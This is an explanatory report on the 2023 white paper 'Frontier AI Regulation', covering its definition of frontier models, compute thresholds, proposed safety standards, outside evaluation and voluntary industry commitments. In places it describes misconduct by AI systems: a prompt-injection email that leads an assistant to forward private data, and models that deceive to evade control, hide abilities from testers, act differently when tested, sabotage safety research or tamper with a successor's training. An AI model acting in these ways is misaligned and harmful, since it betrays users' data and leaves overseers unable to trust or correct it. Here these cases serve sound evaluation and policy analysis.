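# The safety standards proposed in "Frontier AI Regulation" (Anderljung et al., 2023)

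## What did the 2023 paper propose, and why?

The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* (Anderljung et al., 2023) sets out how governments might regulate the most capable artificial intelligence models. The first version appeared on 6 July 2023, about seven months after the launch of ChatGPT, and the fourth on 7 November. It had twenty-four authors, and the corresponding authors were Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and Anton Korinek of the Brookings Institution and the University of Virginia. Others came from universities, think tanks and the law firm Akin Gump, and several worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would have to follow the proposed rules. A later section discusses the suspicion this aroused.

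According to a note on the first page, being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim. The group disagreed on some points, including how to define "frontier AI." One member, Sara Hooker, later wrote at length against a regulatory tool that the paper had suggested.

### What counts as a frontier AI model

A foundation model is trained on broad data and can then be adapted to many tasks. Large language models are the most familiar example. Anderljung and colleagues defined a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception.

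"Frontier AI Regulation" covers models that "could" be dangerous because many of the precautions it proposes, especially testing, have to happen before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. A rule that waited for proof would start too late. In 2023 it would also have applied to no models, since Anderljung et al. did not think any deployed foundation model yet had capabilities this dangerous. They thought the next generation might, and that it would be prudent for regulators to assume so.

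The definition leaves out narrow systems, even deadly ones. Researchers once set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues preferred more targeted laws for such systems, because their developers intend the harm or can at least foresee it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges a drawback of tying the definition to danger, which is that somebody must judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before deciding whether the rules apply to it. Some of its authors would have preferred to regulate any development that advances the limits of what AI can do, whatever its risk. Toner and Fist favored that approach in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, written after a series of expert workshops, although Tim Fist was also an author of the white paper. They noted that a risk-based category will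 in time include models far behind the state of the art, which doesn't fit the usual meaning of "frontier". A category based on the cutting edge has the opposite problem, because a dangerous model would drop out of it as soon as enough rivals had overtaken it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) added severe danger to the definition of frontier AI models. It was not quite the first to use the term, although Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in a Lawfare article with the same main title, wrote that the white paper had "introduced" it. In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues had already used "frontier models" in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* for models that come near or exceed the average capability of the best existing ones and that also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. The two papers share seven authors, and the July paper quotes the May definition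 in a footnote. The phrase "frontier AI" is older still. *Frontier AI* (Making Science Public, 2023) traced it to news reports from 2018, several of them Chinese, where it meant advanced research.

### Three problems, and why rules about use were not enough

Most of the AI rules in force or under discussion in 2023 focused on where AI is used, such as in policing or safety-critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought these rules were valuable but expected them to miss some of the most serious risks, and they named three problems that explain why.

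The Unexpected Capabilities Problem is that developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and they cannot fully find out by testing because the range of possible tasks is too large. Users keep discovering new abilities after release. Anderljung and Korinek noted that the language model GPT-3 had been widely available to researchers for nine months before anyone found that asking it to think step by step made it much better at solving problems. This technique is one kind of post-deployment enhancement, a change after release that makes a model more capable. Other kinds include fine-tuning (further training on specialised data) and access to outside tools.

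The Deployment Safety Problem is that nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what its developer wants and refuse everything else. For example, an attacker might email someone whose AI assistant reads their messages. The email looks innocent to the user but contains text that the model treats as an instruction, and the model forwards the user's private data. Developers patch such holes, but attackers keep looking for new ones. Harm also often depends on context the developer never sees, since a model that can write a company newsletter can also write propaganda.

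"Frontier AI Regulation" also describes the Proliferation Problem. Training the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one cost vastly less, so far more people can misuse a model than can build one. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMa and gave its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. A developer who deliberately publishes a model's weights, called an open-weight release in this report, gives up control in the same way. The paper argued that developers of frontier models should not do this until they could show it was safe.

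If a model has a dangerous ability that its developer missed, the safeguards may not cover it, and once copies are in circulation nobody can recall them. Rules about use work on hospitals and banks, which a regulator can find and fine, but they work much less well on criminal gangs or hostile states. Even rules that begin at deployment may come too late, because thieves can take a model while it is still in the laboratory and companies often use a model internally before they release it. "Frontier AI Regulation" therefore concludes that regulation should cover development, deployment and the period after release, as well as use. Anderljung and Korinek compared this with aviation, where the US regulator approves a new aircraft before it flies and there are separate rules for pilots, maintenance and passengers.

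The proposal rests partly on the assumption that frontier models cost so much to train that only a handful of companies can build them, few enough for a regulator to watch. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that if millions of people could build such models, it might make more sense to regulate their use and strengthen society's defences.

### Are sudden capabilities an artefact of measurement?

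Part of the evidence for the Unexpected Capabilities Problem was under dispute when the paper came out. As developers train models with more computing power and data, average error on the training objective falls smoothly and predictably, but particular skills don't always improve this way. On tasks such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, researchers had found that models scored close to zero until they reached a certain scale, then improved abruptly. They called these abilities "emergent".

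Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the abruptness comes mainly from how researchers score the models. Suppose a task requires ten correct digits in a row and the grader gives no partial credit. A model that gets each digit right half the time will pass about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent per digit it passes about one time in nine, and at 95 per cent about six times in ten. The score seems to leap even though the underlying skill has grown steadily. Much of the abruptness disappears with a measure that gives partial credit.

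Anderljung and colleagues responded in an appendix that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, because people care whether a self-driving car crashes and whether a sum is right. They also doubted that measures giving partial credit would help forecasters much, because nobody knows beforehand which of them will predict the result of interest. For example, a wrong answer to a mathematics problem could be scored by how close it is to the correct number or by how many mistaken steps the solver made, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and the two measures can give different forecasts.

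This reply holds up, though it leaves open whether skills really jump and defends only the weaker claim that people cannot yet forecast when a model will become good enough at something to matter. That is enough for the regulatory argument. The measurement objection also doesn't affect the other reasons for the problem, since no tester can try every task and users will keep finding enhancements after release. A year later, Hooker (2024) reviewed the forecasting record in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* and found it poor, with exceptions such as code generation, which had improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of computing power. Other skills had scaled erratically, so the seriousness of the problem probably depends on which danger a regulator has in mind.

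### The three building blocks

Anderljung and colleagues named three building blocks that a regulatory regime would probably need. They focused mainly on the United States and hoped that other countries could adapt the ideas.

The first building block is a process for developing safety standards, meaning agreed statements of what a developer should do to build and release a model safely. Developers would pilot practices with academics and civil society. The practices that worked would become best practice, then national and international standards, and eventually perhaps law. "Frontier AI Regulation" calls for the process to involve, at a minimum, ethics and safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives. Governments could help by funding research, helping an independent auditing industry grow, and requiring evidence of safety when they buy AI systems.

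The second is regulatory visibility, because regulators need to know what developers are building. They might learn this from voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits, or employees who are legally protected when they report a danger.

The third block is compliance. The mildest version is self-regulation, in which companies certify that they follow the standards. A stronger version gives a public supervisory authority the power to investigate developers and to fine or publicly name offenders. The strongest is licensing, which requires a developer to get government permission before deploying a frontier model and possibly before developing one. "Frontier AI Regulation" argues that self-regulation is unlikely to be enough, but it reserves licensing for the highest-risk activities and says it may be excessive for the models of 2023. It calls for work on standards to begin immediately,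 before strict enforcement, for reasons covered in a later section.

"Frontier AI Regulation" also suggests an initial list of safety standards, which is separate from the standards-making process, though readers often merge the two. The list asks developers to assess risks, let outside experts examine their models, match the terms of release to the assessed risk, and keep monitoring models after release. The authors expected the process to revise these four standards and add stricter ones for frontier models. A government could therefore set up the process and still reject every item on the list, and a company could adopt all four before any such process exists.

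### The figure of 10^26 operations

None of this tells a developer whether the rules apply to a particular model. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their definition was too imprecise for a statute, and they looked for a better one in an appendix. A developer had to be able to tell before training began whether a planned model would fall under the rules. This requirement excluded any test on the finished model and favoured a measure of what goes into it.

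Training compute was the obvious measure for deciding which models the standards would cover. It is counted in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Developers plan it carefully in advance, it is fairly objective, and more of it has tended to produce broader and stronger capabilities. "Frontier AI Regulation" suggested, as an example, a blanket exemption for models trained with fewer than about 10^26 operations. By the estimates it cited, that was perhaps more than anyone had yet used on a single model, and would cost around $100 million or more in compute alone. The exemption was meant to keep small companies and academics from having to wonder whether they were covered.

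"Frontier AI Regulation" made no definite recommendation on a training compute threshold, and it listed problems with using one. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a model just under a fixed threshold becomes more likely to be dangerous each year. The paper suggested that the threshold could perhaps fall by a formula tied to new models' scores on standard tests, much as US law adjusts sums of money for inflation. Someone might also take an openly released model from below the threshold and train it further until it crossed. One possible remedy was to set minimal requirements for openly releasing models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less compute, or roughly 10^24 to 10^25 operations if the threshold is 10^26.

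The most sustained criticism of compute thresholds came from Hooker, who co-wrote the paper, in a 2024 essay written with feedback from Anderljung. Hooker directs it at the fixed thresholds that governments had by then adopted, which were 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. Hooker argues that no policy has justified its number. Smaller models had come to outperform much larger ones, and the best daily scores of small models on one public leaderboard rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Training compute also doesn't reflect what happens after training, such as letting a model reason at length or search for documents before it answers. And the rules did not specify how to count operations when a system combines several models.

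This partly answers the white paper's suggestion. The paper's reasons for its figure concern novelty and cost, but exempting models below the line means claiming that they have no reasonable probability of being dangerous. Hooker's evidence weakens that claim without refuting it. The leaderboard sorts models by size rather than by operations, and Hooker says no model in use at the time had reached 10^26. The comparisons therefore show a loose link between scale and performance among models below the line, but they do not show that any of those models was dangerous.

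Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute thresholds as one tool among many, useful as a first filter that picks out models for closer study. This defence works better for models above the threshold than for those below it, because later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but an exempt model never reaches those tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a developer might produce a capable model that stays below the threshold, by training it on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation) or by fine-tuning an existing one, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites the white paper in support of compute as a stand-in for risk, but calls compute "only a very imperfect proxy" and advises against letting it determine whether a risky activity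 may go ahead.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. That is hard to reconcile with a summary of the white paper, published under the same main title, in which Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected the rules to burden only a "handful of well-resourced companies".

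Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a moving one, giving extra scrutiny to the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked on an index of several risk measures. The white paper's falling threshold was a step towards this, though it would fall for every model and not single out enhanced small models. But ranking finished models loses the predictability that made compute attractive to Anderljung and colleagues. A developer planning a training run cannot know how its model will rank against models that other companies have yet to report.

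## What would the suggested safety standards require of a developer?

A developer whose planned model falls under the rules would have to meet the four suggested standards, which range from risk assessment to monitoring after release. Anderljung and colleagues thought versions of these standards would also suit other foundation models, largely because standards specific to frontier AI barely existed yet.

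### Testing for danger and for control

A risk assessment covers a model's dangerous capabilities and its controllability, or how reliably it does what its developer or user intends. Training can take several months, and developers commonly save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, to track progress. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators might require safety tests on these checkpoints, because a dangerous ability could appear halfway through training and then spread or grow stronger.

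In 2023, testers mostly evaluated a model for dangerous capabilities by choosing an unwanted behaviour, such as designing a new biochemical weapon or persuading someone to commit a crime, and trying to get the model to produce it, a practice called red-teaming. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that the methods were immature. They wanted tests that were cheaper and safer to run, relied as little as possible on the tester's judgement, and strongly indicated whether the model had the capability. They also hoped developers could one day predict dangerous capabilities from a model's data, algorithm and compute, and so avoid training such models.

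"Frontier AI Regulation" predicts that controllability will be harder to test. A developer can check how often a model makes things up, or whether it still refuses harmful requests when someone works hard to trick it. It is much harder to find out whether a model can hide its abilities from its testers. The paper therefore suggests looking inside the model as well. For example, if a model internally represents what a user believes, and this affects what it tells that user is true, that would suggest it can manipulate people through their beliefs.

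Testers now attempt some of this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute gave four models a simulated job as a research assistant in an AI laboratory and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. The institute also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use. A model that can tell the difference may behave well only during tests, which would make a good result weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

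Measurements of plain ability are also unreliable, because they can leave a lot to the tester's judgement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and warned that the result depended heavily on METR's own methodological choices.

### Dangerous compared with what?

Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it. If anyone can already look up how to make a weapon, a model that repeats the instructions adds little risk. They say developers should also consider society's defences, and weigh the benefits of a release when deciding whether to go ahead.

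*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports an unusually direct attempt to measure this comparison. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The people judging the results did not know who was in which group.

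Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the procedures before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

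The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish the core tasks. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it does not prove that the models were harmless. The researchers also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since more skilled users or better tools might get more out of a model. The trial does give a reason to doubt that written biology tests, on which the same generation of models had beaten experts, show what a novice can do at a laboratory bench.

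The trial shows that a developer could test counterfactual risk directly under the proposed standard, but not quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model while the trial was running, and the results came out six months after it ended. Few companies would hold back a release for that long. Even if a larger trial showed for certain that a model made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed, a regulator would still have to decide whether to call it dangerous, because Anderljung and colleagues did not say how big an increase in risk is "significant".

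### Letting outsiders check the work

Developers have obvious reasons to judge their own models kindly, so the white paper calls for external scrutiny, particularly before release, and sets five conditions for it:

- **Expertise:** Auditors and red-teamers need experience with the latest models, because drawing out a new model's abilities is partly an art.
- **Access:** They should be able to test the model much as a future customer would meet it, including the features built around it.
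- **Resources and time:** They need enough of both, and enough information, since a shallow audit can give false assurance.
- **Reporting:** The results should go to the public or to a suitable regulator, with care for privacy, trade secrets and dangerous details.
- **Updates:** Outsiders should be able to review a proposed change to a released model quickly, before it takes effect.

The standard calls for "independent scrutiny", but independence is not one of the five conditions. Anderljung and Korinek addressed this omission in 2024, writing that scrutiny must be independent and that evaluators need a "searching attitude", meaning they actively look for flaws instead of just running a fixed set of tests.

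In the autumn of 2026, two leading developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. These arrangements are voluntary and are a good test of the five conditions.

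Expertise is the easiest condition to satisfy, since these organisations specialise in studying frontier models. The companies differ on access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff at Anthropic have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope. For instance, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the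 commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of the pledge.

Both companies nevertheless let their embedded evaluators see more than the 2023 access condition required. That condition describes someone who tests the model from a future customer's position. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too little. A misaligned model might do damage inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with its successor's training, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as the model. The argument is persuasive, and it follows from the white paper's concern about what can happen before deployment. A developer could therefore meet the 2023 condition and still leave outsiders unable to see an important part of the risk.

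Resources and time are less certain. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), while Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a much larger commitment, with Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expecting to invest at least $1 billion over five years. But Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It believes evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported wider doubts about the field's independence and the state of the science.

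Reporting has produced the most revealing evidence so far. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require redactions, and it did so in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to tell readers this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

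These terms are still better than those in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the November agreements, OpenAI's assessors publish independently, although the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. The white paper accepted that companies would have secrets, and its proposal that they report to a regulator instead of the public looks useful here. A regulator could read the evidence that Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors, whereas the public largely has to trust METR's judgement.

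The condition about updates is the hardest for short pilots to meet, because an evaluator who leaves after six weeks or four months cannot review a change the company makes the following year.

### Four levels of release

The developer should use the results of the assessment to decide whether and how to release the model. Anderljung and colleagues sketched four tiers and gave an example of each.

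| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer primary-school biology questions and some harder ones | Release it with no extra restrictions under frontier AI rules. Other AI laws still apply. |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new ideas | Release it, restrict transfers of the weights to high-risk parties, and monitor it carefully. After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, it could move to the "no severe risk" tier. |
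| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but, without strong safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Release it with safeguards such as identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning, bans on certain uses and strict monitoring. Test whether the safeguards work. |
| Severe risks that the developer cannot reduce with enough confidence | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself | Do not release it. Protect it from theft and consider deleting it. Experiment further only with great caution and independent advice, and possibly only with a regulator's approval. |

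A model initially qualifies for the "no severe risk" tier only if it is extremely unlikely to pose a severe risk, even after substantial post-deployment enhancements. Users often find new abilities in models, so many advanced models would probably start in the uncertain tier. After a year, they could leave that tier if there were no clear evidence of danger, which is a much weaker requirement.

The one-year period is only an example, and past discoveries give it mixed support. Researchers took nine months to discover step-by-step prompting in GPT-3, which would have fallen within the year. But Anderljung and colleagues also mention a user who found, years after GPT-3 was first deployed, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. That fault was harmless, but a dangerous one could stay hidden just as long.

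The white paper calls for clear protocols for assigning models to tiers but doesn't specify who should write them or who makes the final decision. Anderljung and Korinek later called it a "considerable challenge" to decide which risks are unacceptable. Companies were then making such decisions themselves, and Anderljung and Korinek wanted governments, outside experts and affected people to take part. For the riskiest systems, they suggested a "safety case", in which the company has to persuade a regulator that its model is safe enough. This would put the burden of proof on the company, and a licence could depend on it.

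### After release: a hypothetical case

A model's tier can change even when the model stays the same. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested that developers repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update. They also suggested that developers set up ways for people to report incidents, keep track of new enhancement techniques, and be legally and technically able to withdraw a model at short notice.

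A hypothetical company has trained a general-purpose assistant. Tests by the company and outside experts show that the assistant can explain known security flaws in software but cannot find new ones. Nobody is sure what it could do with better tools, so the company places it in the uncertain tier. The company has to guess at the tier because the white paper does not define how much uncertainty is "notable".

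The company releases the assistant through an API, an interface that lets customers use a model without having a copy of it. It keeps the weights from high-risk parties, another term it has to define for itself. After three months it repeats the light assessment and finds nothing new.

In the fifth month, an outside programmer publishes a tool that lets the assistant run code, read the error messages and try again. With this tool, the assistant can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. The company has not updated anything, and its next regular check is a month away, so it will notice in time only if it has been following new publications and watching what customers build. Once it notices, it must reassess the assistant, but the white paper sets no deadline and does not specify how strong the evidence must be before the company acts.

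The company now compares what attackers can do with the assistant to what they could already do with existing hacking software. It also considers how much the assistant helps defenders find and repair the same flaws. If it concludes that the danger is severe but that professional security teams can use the assistant safely, the assistant moves to the tier for models with some severe risks and some safe uses. The company must then promptly check who its customers are, forbid them from using the assistant for attacks, and monitor use much more strictly. It may also have to offer the security features only to approved teams. It must test these safeguards, but the proposed standards give no figure for how reliable they have to be.

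If attackers keep getting around them, the assistant belongs in the top tier and the company has to withdraw it. It can do so because customers never held a copy. It could not have withdrawn an open-weight release, which is why this standard conflicts with publishing weights. Withdrawal can itself cause harm if, say, a hospital relies on the assistant, and Anderljung and colleagues advised against such uses unless strong precautions are in place. They did not say what happens after a withdrawal. If software makers repair the flaws and the danger passes, somebody has to decide whether the assistant can return to a lower tier and whether a new 12-month period begins.

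### Further practices, and how much experts agreed

The white paper adds five practices that may be appropriate only for frontier models. Developers should avoid large jumps in capability from one model to the next. A standard might define a large jump as a multiple of the compute used to train the largest model known to be safe. Developers should also use the best available alignment techniques, which are methods for making a model pursue the goals its developer intends. Before training, they should try to predict the new model's abilities, for example from small-scale versions. They should also have strong internal governance, such as an internal audit team, and state-of-the-art security against theft. Anderljung and Korinek later moved security into the main list and suggested that companies might spend at least 20 per cent of their budgets on safety.

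The white paper cites a survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), to support several of its standards. In April and May 2023, the researchers invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do, and 51 replied. Of those who replied, 98 per cent somewhat or strongly agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment. Dangerous capability evaluations, outside audits and red-teaming received the same level of agreement. On average, 85 per cent agreed with each statement.

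Schuett and colleagues chose respondents for their knowledge of AI safety and governance rather than at random, and acknowledged a probable bias towards experts they already knew. Twenty-five respondents worked at AI companies, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society. The white paper appeared two months later, and its twenty-four authors included at least seven respondents and two of the survey's seven authors, so the survey is not a fully independent endorsement.

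The statements were also easy to agree with. The risk assessment statement called for "extensive measures" before deploying powerful models, without specifying the measures or when companies should begin them. The survey is decent evidence that people in the field, including company staff, thought these practices were sensible. It cannot show that the practices work, or that the same people would accept a particular test or a delayed release.

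Respondents gave less support to statements that would have restricted companies more directly. On a scale from −2 to 2, company staff rated notifying a government before deploying a powerful model at 0.5 on average, while academics rated it at 1.5, though with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. The statement that companies should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones drew the most disagreement, from 16 per cent of those who answered. "Frontier AI Regulation" lists a version of that statement first among its additional practices.

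## Why did the paper want standards before licensing, and what do they need from the other two blocks?

A government that wanted to license frontier models in 2023 would have had no settled test for applicants to pass. Anderljung and colleagues therefore urged governments to start developing standards immediately and to be more careful about strict enforcement.

### The argument for this order

"Frontier AI Regulation" argues for setting standards before licensing because the tests were still immature. A government that wrote detailed rules at that point might put the wrong ones into law, where they are hard to change. Badly aimed rules could also burden firms that pose little danger, or slow research on making AI reliable and safe, which would worsen the problem the rules were meant to solve.

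Regulators also lacked expertise. An agency that knows much less than the companies it oversees has to rely on them for information and advice, and may end up serving their interests (regulatory capture). Anderljung and colleagues suggested precautions such as consulting many interest groups, using independent experts, and making officials wait before they take jobs with companies they regulated. But they thought the first priority was to invest in standards, the tests that make standards usable, and government staff who understand AI.

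"Frontier AI Regulation" said that governments could encourage standards and consider increasing regulatory visibility "today", so visibility didn't have to wait for standards. It attached conditions only to the tougher tools. Licensing, for example, would need evidence of a potential for large-scale harm and signs that other approaches were inadequate.

The paper is much vaguer about the conditions for strict enforcement in general. Its section on "pre-conditions" mostly describes dangers to avoid, and doesn't specify how reliable the tests must be or how many experts a regulator needs before enforcement can begin. This is a weakness, because a company that dislikes regulation can always argue that the science isn't ready. Anderljung and colleagues also warned against moving too slowly and wrote that uncertainty should not delay immediate action, but they gave governments no way to tell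 when they had waited long enough.

### From a company's pilot to a legal duty

Safety standards that begin as company pilots stay voluntary until a legislature or regulator makes them compulsory. For example, a company may develop a test of whether its model can find unknown security flaws. Even if other developers adopt the test and standards bodies formalise it, developers can still legally ignore it.

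Some of this work had begun by 2023. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a framework for managing AI risks, Britain had set up an AI Standards Hub, and the European Commission had asked two European standards bodies to prepare standards for its planned AI Act. But Anderljung and colleagues found no comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities.

A law can give a standard legal effect without copying its text. Since the 1980s, the European Union has written product safety laws that set broad requirements and leave the technical details to standards. For instance, a law might require a system to be "sufficiently robust", and a standard would specify how to measure that. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the law (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024, *From Principles to Rules*). Experts can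 then update the standard without changing the law, which partly addresses the worry about fixing rules too early.

### What regulators need to see

Regulators need visibility to know which companies and models the standards should cover, and whether the standards address the right dangers. For example, if companies' reports showed that dangerous abilities mostly appeared when customers fine-tuned a model, the standards would need to focus more on fine-tuning. Anderljung and colleagues warned that without such information, regulators might choose the wrong targets or write ineffective rules. They also warned that the information could help a thief or a hostile government, so regulators should collect only what they need and let few people see it.

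The abstract mentions "registration and reporting requirements", but the body of the paper develops only reporting. Its section on visibility doesn't explain who would register what, or when. The closest the paper comes is an analogy, in its section on licensing, to a US programme that requires people who handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register with the government. In January 2024, Anderljung and Korinek included "model registration" in a list of visibility measures, again without details.

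This gap matters because a regulator can't ask for a missing report from a company it doesn't know about. With a register of planned training runs, the regulator could know whose reports to expect, although a developer determined to hide could also choose not to register.

Visibility is not enough by itself either. Anderljung and Korinek thought it unclear what the government could do if the US Department of Commerce learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The president has emergency powers, and other agencies can act against unfair business practices or the spread of weapons technology, but nobody designed those powers for this purpose.

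### Would voluntary standards be enough?

The simplest way to get developers to follow a standard is to let them adopt it voluntarily. Anderljung and colleagues thought this would help build the organisations and skills that stricter regulation needs later, but in 2023 they mostly asserted that it would not be enough. Schuett and colleagues later explained more fully that competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety, that other people suffer much of the harm from an accident, and that the damages could exceed what the company can pay. They also thought democratic governments should have a say in how such a powerful technology develops.

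There is now some evidence about how voluntary promises work in practice. In July 2023, the month the white paper appeared, seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, and protect model weights. Nine more companies signed later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in material the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently. They agreed on about 76 per cent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

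The average company scored 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13.3 per cent. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered every kind of risk named in the commitments, and only they had arrangements that counted as sharing information with the government.

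Protection of model weights had the lowest score. The study's abstract gives an average of 17 per cent, but its results section gives 22.9 per cent. Only the lower figure can be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three criteria, so the average could not have been above 21 per cent.

These scores measure public evidence, and a company may have kept a promise without publishing proof. It may have a good reason not to publish, since a detailed description of its security could help an attacker. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. Many of the 16 companies also don't build frontier models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most advanced systems, averaged 74.4 per cent, while the other ten averaged 40.7 per cent.

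The study shows that outsiders often couldn't tell whether companies had kept their promises, and Wang and colleagues point out that the White House had created no mechanism for monitoring them. It doesn't prove that the leading developers broke their word, or that they would have behaved better under a law. The findings support the call for compulsory reporting more directly than the call for licences.

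### Penalties and licences

A supervisory authority would leave companies less free to ignore the standards. Anderljung and colleagues borrowed many of its possible powers from financial regulation. It could publicly name and fine offenders, demand documents, inspect a company's premises and order audits. In the worst cases, it could keep a company out of the market. US law also allows the financial regulator to ban people from serving as directors of publicly traded companies.

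These penalties apply after a company has broken the rules, whereas a licence lets the government stop a dangerous activity before it starts. Under a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that it met specified safety standards before releasing a frontier model widely, and keep meeting them to keep the licence. This is the closest link between the standards and compliance blocks. It is also a strong reason to begin with standards, because without them officials would have to decide each application largely at their own discretion.

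A development licence would apply earlier and might require good security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that a deployment licence would miss models that a company never intends to release, as well as the risks of theft and internal use before release. They compared a development licence to the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs in the United States before anyone can test it. They also suggested that governments help smaller developers with the cost of complying, so that licensing doesn't shut out new companies.

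### Were the proposals too weak?

Soon after the white paper appeared, the commentator Zach Stein-Perlman welcomed it but called its proposals unambitious and its suggestion of licensing half-hearted. Stein-Perlman objected most to a passage that reserved the harshest penalties for "particularly egregious" violations. The paper's example was a company that repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals do billions of dollars of damage, while ignoring a regulator's explicit instructions. Stein-Perlman argued that if a single violation could kill everyone, regulators must prevent it by overseeing training runs and stopping those that break the rules.

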